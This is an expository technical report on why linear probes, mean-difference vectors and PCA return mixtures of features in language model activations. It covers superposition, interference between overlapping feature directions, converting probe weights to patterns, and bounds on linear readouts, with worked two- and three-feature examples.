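# Why linear probes and PCA recover mixtures of features in language model activations

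## Activations, feature directions and the two methods

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers who want to know what a model represents about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true or whether the writer is angry, often look for a single direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the concept. Two common methods for finding one are the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no labels. Both methods return a direction whatever the activations look like. That direction is usually a mixture of several things the model represents, and the mixing has several separate causes.

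### The linear picture

An activation is a d-dimensional vector h, where d is several thousand in large models. Most studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, with a value f_j for how strongly the property is present. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat any function from texts to numbers as a feature, such as whether the text is a question, whether it is about dogs, or whether a number should come next. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had considered a similar definition and thought it too loose, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature when it seems to be a mixture of the features "cat" and "car". They were also dissatisfied with limiting features to properties that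 people understand, since a model might use a property that nobody understands yet. They instead used properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. No definition is generally accepted, although calling a direction a mixture requires some view of what the unmixed features are.

In the linear picture, each feature j has a direction w_j of its own, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

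h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n

Here n is the number of features. On any one input most of the values are zero, and k stands for the largest number of features active at once. The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activation is linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have good reason to store things this way: each layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. (Garg and colleagues show that linear storage does not by itself guarantee an accurate linear readout.)

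Whether features correspond to directions in the activations also depends on which features are chosen. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones in the model's activations reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

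### What each method takes in and returns

We get a single number from an activation h by taking its inner product v · h with a vector v, called the readout direction. We multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

A linear probe takes in a set of activations with a label for each, say 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. It returns a readout direction v and an offset b, which together give an estimated probability that the label is 1:

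p = σ(v · h + b)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts v and b until the estimates fit the labels as well as they can. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a general tool for studying deep networks and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures a layer without altering the network. The paper also pointed out that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But training scores v only on how well it predicts the label, not on whether it lies along the direction in which the network stores the feature.

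The mean-difference direction needs the same labelled activations and no training at all. It is the average activation μ₊ over examples with the label minus the average μ₋ over examples without it:

m = μ₊ − μ₋

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used it to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. This direction serves both as a readout and as a vector to add to activations.

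PCA takes in activations alone. One subtracts their mean μ and computes the covariance matrix C, a d-by-d table that records how each pair of entries varies together:

C = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, the variance of the readout v · h. Each later component maximizes the variance among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. These components are the leading eigenvectors of C, as the review *Representation Learning* (2012) explains. The calculation does not refer to any concept, so the researcher must either interpret the components afterwards or arrange the data so that the concept of interest accounts for most of the variation. Marks and Tegmark arranged their data this way, using sets of simple statements that varied little except in truth. In two of the larger LLaMA-2 models, the true statements separated from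 the false ones in the top two components. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes another arrangement, which runs PCA on differences between activations. The first component becomes the concept's "reading vector", and the researcher uses labels to choose its sign.

### Where one direction per concept came from

Before large language models, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that, with the word vectors learned by a neural language model, King minus Man plus Woman gives a vector very close to Queen. They proposed that each relation between words has a characteristic offset, and used these offsets to correctly answer almost 40 per cent of a set of analogy questions about grammar. There was doubt almost from the start about how far such results generalise. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors,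 scored 75 per cent on one analogy test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

Probing extended the idea from word vectors to the inside of deep networks. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each stage of ResNet-50, an image recognition network, and found that the error fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. They designed the probes to test whether information about a factor is present at a given place in a network. A low error shows that the information is present, but not which direction the network itself uses for the factor.

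Elhage and colleagues then popularized the general claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, calling it the "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They object, with some justification, that most of this literature relies on a version too weak to refute. Known counterexamples already contradict the strong version, which holds that all features have linear directions. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features have linear directions, so a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one feature in one model, at one layer and on one body of data, and separating the claim that a feature is readable from the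 claim that the model uses it.

Steering provided evidence about whether models use feature directions. If a model records a feature by adding w_j to its activation, a researcher can add the same vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark intervened along their truth directions and got models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

Both uses are now routine in research on how models behave. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each role and ran PCA on the averages. The first component ranged from roles like bard and ghost to roles like consultant and reviewer. The researchers then computed a mean difference, the model's default Assistant activation minus the average over the roles, and found that its cosine similarity with the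 first component exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) They recommend the mean difference for other models, because the first component is not guaranteed to be an Assistant axis there. Holding activations within a normal range along the Assistant axis made harmful replies rarer without degrading the models' capabilities.

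Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built 171 "emotion vectors" for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, and the vector was the average activation on those stories minus the average across all emotions. Because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the activations along these vectors, the researchers ran PCA on neutral text and removed from every vector the components that explained half the variance in that text's activations. They suspect that some contamination from the stories remains. They used the resulting vectors as probes and for steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model considered an activity raised its stated preference for that activity by 212 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and adding "hostile" lowered it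 by 303.

### Superposition and rotated codes

A d-dimensional space contains at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Suppose w_1, …, w_n are nonzero and mutually orthogonal, and c_1 w_1 + … + c_n w_n = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with any w_i gives c_i (w_i · w_i) = 0, because orthogonality removes every other term. Since w_i is nonzero, c_i must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors. If a layer represents more than d features as directions, at least two of those directions must overlap.

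However, the overlaps can be small. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost orthogonal directions, with every pairwise cosine below some small threshold, grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a layer uses this to store more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which the features' values can still be recovered. The more precise definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires every feature in the set to have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder, linear or not, to return all the values to within a chosen tolerance.

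*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of recovery with three features in a plane. Their directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −0.5, and their values can only be zero or more. If a single feature is active with value t, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are active with equal values, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it would be if none were active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning a small k. In this example it also depends on replacing negative numbers with zero, a nonlinear step that no linear probe can perform.

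Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, don't necessarily indicate superposition, though people often infer it from them. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along the axes of two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate them by 45 degrees. The feature directions become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the inner product of the two directions is still zero, and a readout along either direction returns that feature's value with no interference from the other. The mixing here comes from the choice of axes, so rotating back removes it. No rotation can remove superposition, because rotations leave inner products unchanged. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect features to line up with individual entries, so mixed entries there are weak evidence of superposition. Researchers still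 dispute how much of the mixing in trained models comes from superposition.

### Mixed scores and mixed directions

Suppose a researcher wants to read feature i with a readout direction v. Substituting the linear picture into v · h gives

v · h = f_i (v · w_i) + sum over all j ≠ i of f_j (v · w_j)

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. If v · w_j is nonzero for some other feature that occurs in the data, the readout also changes with that feature, giving a mixed score. A mixed direction is a different problem, in which v is a weighted sum of several feature directions, so adding it to an activation changes several features at once.

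When all the feature directions are orthogonal, a vector has either both faults or neither. A vector built from three feature directions then responds to exactly those three features, and a vector along w_i alone responds only to feature i. When directions overlap, a vector can have one fault without the other. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions are not orthogonal. A probe reads "cat" perfectly if it is orthogonal to the "happy" direction, but then it cannot lie along the "cat" direction, so steering with it also changes "happy". Steering with the pure "cat" direction avoids this, but using that direction as a probe gives a score that also changes when the text is happy.

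*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly distinguishes two senses of "linear". Prediction needs the perpendicular to a plane that separates two classes, while intervention needs the direction in which an activation must move to pass from one class to the other. In trained models, the two can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes across 25 tasks and two models. The median cosine between the mean-difference direction and the probe's "activation pattern" (the covariance matrix times the probe's weights) was 0.99. The median cosine between the weights themselves and that pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

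A single vector can serve both purposes, as the emotion vectors do, to the extent that the concept's direction is orthogonal to the directions of the other features that vary in the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that orthogonality is rarely perfect in practice.

Two features in two dimensions are enough to work through the difference by hand. Let both directions have length one:

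w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)

The two feature directions have an inner product of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. An activation in this small model is h = (f_1 + 0.6 f_2, 0.8 f_2). With only the first feature present at value 1, the activation is (1, 0). With only the second it is (0.6, 0.8), and with both it is (1.6, 0.8). The obvious way to read the first feature is to project the activation onto that feature's own direction, v = w_1, which gives f_1 + 0.6 f_2. This score mixes the two features even though the direction belongs only to the first, so a text with f_1 = 0 and f_2 = 1 scores 0.6. The mixing comes from the overlap alone and not from superposition, since n equals d here and each activation still determines both values exactly.

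## Why a probe's weights differ from the feature's direction

Reading the first feature along its own direction gave the mixed score f_1 + 0.6 f_2. A different readout direction removes the second term. In the readout equation (the expansion of v · h given earlier), any other feature's value f_j enters the score only through the number v · w_j. If the features can vary freely, the score equals f_i on every input exactly when

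v · w_i = 1, and v · w_j = 0 for every other feature j that occurs in the data.

Neither condition requires v to lie along w_i. The second requires v to be orthogonal to all the other feature directions, and w_i meets that condition only if w_i is orthogonal to them. So a good probe's weights can differ from the feature's direction even when the layer has enough dimensions for all its features and the label is independent of every feature but one.

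### Solving the two-feature example

The two directions were w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Write the unknown readout as v = (a, b). The condition v · w_1 = 1 gives a = 1, and v · w_2 = 0 then gives 0.6 + 0.8b = 0, so b = −0.75. The clean readout of the first feature is therefore

v = (1, −0.75) = 1.5625 w_1 − 0.9375 w_2

The probe v scores the activation (1, 0), where only the first feature is present, at 1. It scores (0.6, 0.8), where only the second is present, at 0, and (1.6, 0.8), where both are, at 1. The score depends only on whether the first feature is present, but v mixes the two features' directions, with a large negative amount of w_2. Its cosine with w_1 is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

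Steering with v also changes the second feature. Adding v, scaled down to (0.64, −0.48), raises f_1 by exactly 1 and lowers f_2 by 0.6. If the first feature were truth and the second formality, steering towards truth would also make the text less formal. A researcher who checked the result with the same probe would see the score rise by 1 but miss the change in f_2, because v is orthogonal to w_2. Adding w_1 instead changes only f_1.

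The choice of direction also matters for deleting a feature, which researchers often do by projecting activations onto the space perpendicular to some direction. Projecting out v leaves (0.6 f_1 + f_2) w_2, which still contains f_1, now mixed with f_2. Projecting out w_1 leaves (0, 0.8 f_2), which removes f_1 completely and keeps f_2 easy to read.

### What training does to the weights

Suppose that the label is the first feature, with f_1 equal to 0 or 1, and that f_2 varies independently of it with variance s². The average of f_2 is then the same in both classes, so it cancels when we subtract one class average from the other, and the mean difference is m = w_1. No training was necessary to find the feature's direction. (When the label also tracks f_2, the cancellation fails.)

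Training a classifier moves the weights away from w_1. The simplest case to calculate is linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that sets

v ∝ S⁻¹ m

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations after we subtract from each one the average of its own class. S therefore records only variation that has nothing to do with the label, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where there is a lot of such variation. Add a little random noise to the example, with variance τ² in every direction. Then S = s² w_2 w_2ᵀ + τ² I, where I is the identity matrix, and inverting it gives

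v ∝ w_1 − 0.6 r w_2, with r = s² / (s² + τ²)

The weights are the feature's own direction minus some of the other feature's direction. How much they subtract depends on how strongly the second feature varies compared with the noise:

| Variance of f_2 divided by noise variance | Readout direction, scaled so that v · w_1 = 1 | Score, leaving out noise | Cosine with w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | f_1 + 0.60 f_2 | 1.00 |
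| 1 | (1, −0.29) | f_1 + 0.37 f_2 | 0.96 |
| 9 | (1, −0.64) | f_1 + 0.09 f_2 | 0.84 |
| very large | (1, −0.75) | f_1 | 0.80 |

The probe does not always match the clean readout because cancelling interference amplifies noise. The clean readout has length 1.25, so it picks up about 1.56 times as much noise variance as w_1 does. For two directions of length one with inner product c, the clean readout has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 when c is 0.9. A probe trained on texts where the second feature hardly varies will therefore keep most of the interference, and its scores will be inaccurate on new texts where that feature varies a lot.

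Most researchers train probes with logistic regression rather than linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, the two methods find the same direction when the activations in each class are Gaussian and the classes have the same covariance. Real activations may not meet these conditions. If a plane separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularization instead converges on the plane with the widest margin to the nearest examples. That plane also tilts, for much the same reason.

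### Comparing the directions inside a language model

Marks and Tegmark objected to using logistic regression to find a truth direction because of this tilt. They imagined a set of statements that vary in truth and, independently, in another feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Even though the labels are not confounded with anything, logistic regression misses the truth direction because it adjusts the weights to reduce interference from the other feature.

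The mass-mean probe instead uses the mean difference m as the candidate feature direction and treats classification as a separate step. On data from the same distribution as the training set, it scores an activation h with σ(m · S⁻¹h), which is linear discriminant analysis. On other datasets, where S may no longer describe the variation, it uses σ(m · h). A researcher can therefore classify with a boundary that allows for interference and still use m, rather than the boundary's perpendicular, as the candidate feature direction.

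In the 13B and 70B LLaMA-2 models, the methods were about equally accurate on new datasets, though the mean difference did worse in the 7B model. The methods differed much more in interventions. Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B and 70B models two labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words, followed by a third for the model to label true or false. They then shifted the residual stream at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction. For the mean-difference probe, they used the plain mean difference without the covariance correction. They sized each shift to move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

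With directions trained on statements about the locations of cities, the logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13 on turning false statements true in the 13B model, and the mean difference had an effect of 0.77. For turning true statements false, the effects were 0.19 and 0.90. In the 70B model, logistic regression was only slightly weaker at turning false statements true, at 0.55 against 0.58, and it was stronger at turning true statements false, at 0.99 against 0.89. Averaged over both kinds of intervention, the mean difference had the larger effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and true/false training set.

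Overlap between two features doesn't fully explain the result in the 13B model. With the same scaling, the probe direction in the two-feature example becomes (0.64, −0.48), which raises f_1 by the full 1. If the model's later layers read truth with the same v as the probe, the two interventions would shift that reading equally. The effect of 0.13 suggests that the later layers read truth differently, and that much of the probe's weight lies along directions they hardly use for it.

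A strong effect doesn't show that a direction represents only truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from text that makes no factual claims, labelled by whether its last token was likely. This direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though probes trained on the same text did worse than chance at classifying truth on some datasets. They suspect it worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements used for the test.

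There is also a theoretical argument for using the mean difference. *Diff in means*, a post from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that neutralizing the mean-difference direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a yes-or-no concept. This generalizes the example above, where projecting out w_1 deleted the first feature but projecting out the probe's weights did not. However, the result concerns information about the label, so if the label tracks several features, erasing that information affects all of them.

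### The boundary and the translation

Schouten and Bloem, in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw their distinction between prediction and intervention with pairs of inputs that differ, ideally, in one feature only, such as a sentence and its negation. Call the two activations in a pair h⁺ and h⁻, measured from the overall average. The boundary's perpendicular, or normal, n only has to put the two activations on opposite sides: n · h⁺ and n · h⁻ must have opposite signs. The translation t has to carry one activation to the other:

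h⁺ = h⁻ + αt for some number α

In the idealized picture, the boundary's normal n and the translation t point the same way when the only other feature has a direction orthogonal to t. If that direction is oblique to t, the whole cloud of activations shears sideways, like a pack of cards pushed at the top. The translation does not change, but the boundary tilts, which turns n away from t.

In principle, such pairs are enough to find both directions. If the two members of a pair have f_1 = ½ and f_1 = −½ and share the same f_2, their difference is w_1, the translation. Their sum is 2 f_2 w_2, so all the sums lie along w_2, and the direction perpendicular to them is the clean readout (1, −0.75), the normal.

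Schouten and Bloem tried to recover the normal and the translation separately. They looked for a normal along which the sums vary much less than the activations do, and for a translation along which the differences vary much more. Both searches depend on the same products of h⁺ with h⁻, but with opposite signs, so they return the same vector. They acknowledge that they did not find a method that separates the two.

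If f_2 in the two-feature example also takes the values ½ and −½ equally often, the version of their formula that subtracts variances returns (0.95, −0.32), a compromise exactly halfway between w_1 and the clean readout. Scaled to respond to f_1 at full strength, it gives the score f_1 + 0.33 f_2. Steering with it lowers f_2 by a third of a unit for every unit it adds to f_1. The version that divides variances returns the clean readout itself, which reads f_1 correctly but is the wrong direction for steering. On real data the two versions classified about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

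### Filters, patterns and the way back from the weights

Researchers who decode brain recordings ran into the problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records the brain signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it too. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

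A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In this report's terms, a filter is a readout direction, and the pattern of a cleanly extracted feature is its feature direction. The sensor example has the same structure as the two-feature example. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), the heartbeat's is (1, 1), and the filter has to be perpendicular to the heartbeat's pattern.

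Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. Measure activations from their average and let z = v · h be the score. We look for a vector a such that

h = a z + remainder, with the remainder uncorrelated with z

Taking the covariance of each side with z removes the remainder. The left side becomes Cv, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the right side becomes a times the variance of z, which is vᵀCv. Hence

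a = Cv / (vᵀCv)

To find the pattern, we multiply the weights by the data covariance C and rescale. In the two-feature example without noise, C = s_1² w_1 w_1ᵀ + s_2² w_2 w_2ᵀ, where s_1² and s_2² are the variances of the two independent features. The weights v = (1, −0.75) satisfy v · w_1 = 1 and v · w_2 = 0, so Cv = s_1² w_1. Dividing by s_1² gives the first feature's direction, w_1 = (1, 0).

Whether this works in general depends on the score. Substituting the linear picture for h gives

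a = sum over all j of w_j × (covariance of f_j with z) / (variance of z)

Every feature that correlates with the score adds its direction to the pattern. So if we ignore noise, the formula recovers w_i when the score correlates only with feature i. This happens when the score tracks only feature i and that feature varies independently of the others.

The pattern of a mixed score generally does not match the feature's direction. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The readout v = w_1 then gives the score f_1 + 0.6 f_2, whose pattern is proportional to w_1 + 0.6 w_2, so the conversion replaces a correct direction with a mixture. Correlated features cause a similar error even when the score is exactly f_1. If f_1 and f_2 have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the pattern is w_1 + 0.5 w_2. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They advise checking how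 accurately a score predicts its target before interpreting its pattern, and they note that one cannot tell from the data alone whether two processes correlate naturally or because of the experiment's design.

For linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least squares, the conversion returns the difference between the two class means, up to scale. This is because the weights are an inverse covariance times the mean difference, and the conversion multiplies them by the covariance. The result holds even if noise has left the score partly mixed. A researcher who wants only the pattern can therefore subtract the two averages without training a probe. For logistic regression and regularized probes, the converted weights match the mean difference only approximately, but the match can be close. This explains why the converted weights of the 150 language model probes described earlier had a median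 cosine of 0.99 with the mean differences, even though the raw weights pointed elsewhere.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, where they knew the true pattern. The signal made up 10 per cent of each recording, a distractor that partly overlapped with it made up 60 per cent, and noise made up the rest. Across 100 datasets, the weights from logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. Regularization raised this to 0.65 when it favoured sparse weights and to 0.76 when it favoured small ones. The converted patterns and the covariance between each sensor and the label both correlated with the true pattern at between 0.96 and 0.99.

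The weights were also large in a corner of the sensor grid where the signal was absent. These large weights recurred so reliably that they would have passed a significance test. They were necessary for the classifier to cancel the distractor, so they were not estimation errors and collecting more data would not have removed them.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in trained image networks. They added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and compared each image with and without the concept to measure how it changed the activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the mean difference aligned better with this change than a linear classifier's weights did, while the classifier separated the images better. The measured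 change is itself a difference between activations, which favours the mean difference. But a steering vector has to reproduce that same change, so the comparison is fair for that use.

They also point out that a classifier's weights depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply one entry of every activation by 1,000, the weight on that entry must shrink by a factor of 1,000 to give the same score, even though the feature's contribution to the entry has grown. Putting all entries on a common scale before training brought the classifier's weights closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was still closer.

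### Directions that nearly coincide

The overlap of 0.6 in the running example is far from the limit. Garg and colleagues show that all the feature directions in a layer can point almost the same way and still allow accurate linear readouts. Their construction starts from vectors c_1, …, c_n, p and q of length one that are nearly orthogonal to each other. Here it is simpler to assume enough dimensions to make them exactly orthogonal. Each feature's direction and its readout direction are then

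w_i = c_i + λp and v_i = c_i + λq

The large shared part λp makes the feature directions similar, but it doesn't affect the readouts because p is orthogonal to every c_i and to q. Multiplying out gives v_i · w_i = 1 and v_i · w_j = 0 for any two different features, so each score depends only on its own feature. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9. The cosine between a feature's direction and its own readout direction is only 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular even though the probe recovers the feature exactly.

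The term λq is there only to show how strange the geometry can get. The shorter readout v_i = c_i is just as clean, and its cosine with w_i is 0.32. Training with a penalty on large weights would favour c_i, since no activation has any component along q. Even so, a low cosine between a probe's weights and the mean difference is not by itself a sign of a bad probe. Two features' scores also don't have to mix just because their directions have a high cosine.

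Garg and colleagues also prove that if the readouts are exact and no feature direction or readout direction is longer than γ, the cosine between w_i and v_i is at least 1/γ². In the construction with λ = 3, both vectors have length √10, so this bound exactly equals the cosine of 0.1 above. If every vector has length at most one, each readout must equal its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be orthogonal. Large angles between weights and features therefore require long vectors, and long readout vectors amplify noise in the activations. Exact cancellation also requires the feature directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

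## More features than dimensions: why no linear readout is clean

In the two-feature example, a clean readout of the first feature existed because a plane has room for a direction perpendicular to w_2. Now add a third feature to the same plane, with direction

w_3 = (−0.6, 0.8)

Any readout that responds to the first feature at full strength has the form v = (1, b), and its score is

v · h = f_1 + (0.8b + 0.6) f_2 + (0.8b − 0.6) f_3

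The second term vanishes only at b = −0.75 and the third only at b = 0.75, so no readout removes both.

| Readout direction | Score | Sum of squared interference weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), cancels feature 2 | f_1 − 1.2 f_3 | 1.44 |
| (1, 0), which is w_1 | f_1 + 0.6 f_2 − 0.6 f_3 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0.75), cancels feature 3 | f_1 + 1.2 f_2 | 1.44 |

The readout that was clean with two features now picks up −1.2 f_3, twice as much of the third feature as w_1 does. A probe trained on texts where the third feature is rare would learn a readout close to this one. On texts where that feature is common, it would do worse than a probe that cancels no interference.

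If features 2 and 3 vary equally and independently, the best of these readouts is w_1 itself, but only because this arrangement is symmetric. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the best readout for any set of directions that spans the space. Let F be the sum of w_j w_jᵀ over all the features. Then

ℓ_i = w_iᵀ F⁻¹ w_i and v_i = F⁻¹ w_i / ℓ_i

Among linear readouts that respond to feature i at full strength, v_i has the smallest possible sum of squared interference weights, 1/ℓ_i − 1. Here ℓ_i is the feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. In the example, the leverages are 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71, so the sums are 0.72, 0.41 and 0.41.

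A readout is clean only if its feature has a leverage of 1. The leverages always sum to d, so when n is greater than d they cannot all be 1, though some can. For example, if features 2 and 3 both pointed along (0, 1), feature 1 would have a clean readout and the other two would share the remaining dimension.

### The least possible overlap

Suppose n feature directions all have length one, and write their inner products w_i · w_j in an n-by-n table. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the table's eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in a d-dimensional space. The squares of all the entries add up to the squares of the eigenvalues, and that sum is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal n/d, which gives n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves the lower bound in Shi and colleagues' survey:

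sum over all i ≠ j of (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − d)/d

For three features in a plane the bound is 1.5, counting each pair twice. The three directions above total 1.60. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach 1.5 exactly. (If their features are uncorrelated and vary equally, PCA has no preferred direction to find.)

Dividing the bound by the number of pairs gives the average squared overlap, and at least one pair must be no better than average. This is the Welch bound:

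largest |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The bound equals 0.5 for three features in a plane, while the worst pair in the example has an overlap of 0.6. When n is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, or about 0.016 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Overlaps this small become a problem only when many of them add up.

The first bound still holds when the readout directions differ from the feature directions. Borobia and colleagues prove that the squared interference weights total at least n(n − d)/d for any readouts with v_i · w_i = 1, because the matrix of products v_i · w_j still has ones on its diagonal and rank at most d. In the example, the best readouts reduce the total from 1.60 to 1.54.

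Getting close to the bound is easy. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05 per cent of it. They then measured 40 sets of directions from trained models: 24 learned by sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large learned set of directions) and 16 taken from one model's own weights. With the best readouts, interference was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the bound. A set of directions can even reach the bound and still be useless. For example, if a layer stores two features along each axis, every feature has a leverage of exactly one half, but no decoder can distinguish the two features on an axis.

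These totals apply to readouts that respond to their own feature at full strength. A regression can reduce its average error by shrinking the scores, which weakens the signal but weakens the interference too. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ². Shi and colleagues show that the mean squared errors of any n linear readouts then add up to at least

σ²(n − d)

If every readout were perfect, the table of products v_i · w_j would be the identity, which has rank n. The table's rank is at most d, so its total squared error from the identity is at least n − d. Under these assumptions, R², the share of a feature's variance that its readout explains, averages at most d/n across the features. In the three-feature example, the best values equal the leverages, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71, which average two thirds. In a layer with ten times as many features as dimensions, the average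 could not exceed 0.1.

### Two rare features in one dimension

The number of active features k does not appear in that last bound, so making features rarer does not raise a linear readout's R². The smallest example, from Shi and colleagues, has two features and a single dimension, with w_1 = +1 and w_2 = −1. The activation is one number:

h = f_1 − f_2

Suppose h = f_1 − f_2, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The covariance of f_1 with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Their squared correlation, which is the R² of the best linear readout of f_1, is 1/2 for every p. That readout is h/2 plus a constant, so its score falls by half a unit whenever feature 2 appears. These errors become less frequent as the features become rarer, but the variance of f_1 shrinks at the same rate.

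A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero, the function known as ReLU, estimates f_1 as max(h, 0) and f_2 as max(−h, 0). It is exactly right when neither feature is active or only one is. When both are active, h is 0 and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability p², which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

| Probability that each feature is active | Best linear R² | ReLU R² |
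|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The ReLU decoder does better than the linear one when p is below one third, because it removes the interference that feature 2 causes when it appears alone, which a linear readout cannot do.

The result also depends on how the researcher scores the probe. A linear classifier that labels feature 1 as active whenever h exceeds 0.5 makes errors only when both features are active, just like the ReLU decoder. With p = 0.01, it would detect 99 per cent of the cases where feature 1 is active and produce no false positives. A linear regression on the same layer would explain half the variance.

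### Stored linearly but not linearly accessible

Classifiers can fail as well when several features are active together. In the three-feature example, let every value be 0 or 1 and consider three texts:

- features 1 and 3 are active, and h = (0.4, 0.8)
- features 1 and 2 are active, and h = (1.6, 0.8)
- only feature 2 is active, and h = (0.6, 0.8)

The third activation lies on the line between the first two. Its score under any linear readout therefore lies between theirs, so if the first two texts score above a threshold, the third does too. No linear probe can classify feature 1 correctly on all three. Yet the eight possible combinations of features give eight different activations, so a lookup table would recover every feature exactly.

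The layer in this example stores feature 1 linearly, but the feature is not linearly accessible, because no single linear map reads it accurately. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions each property requires. They call a set of features linearly accessible if every feature has a readout v_i with

|v_i · h − f_i| < ε

for every activation in which at most k features are nonzero, with values between −1 and 1. The same readouts must work for every combination of active features.

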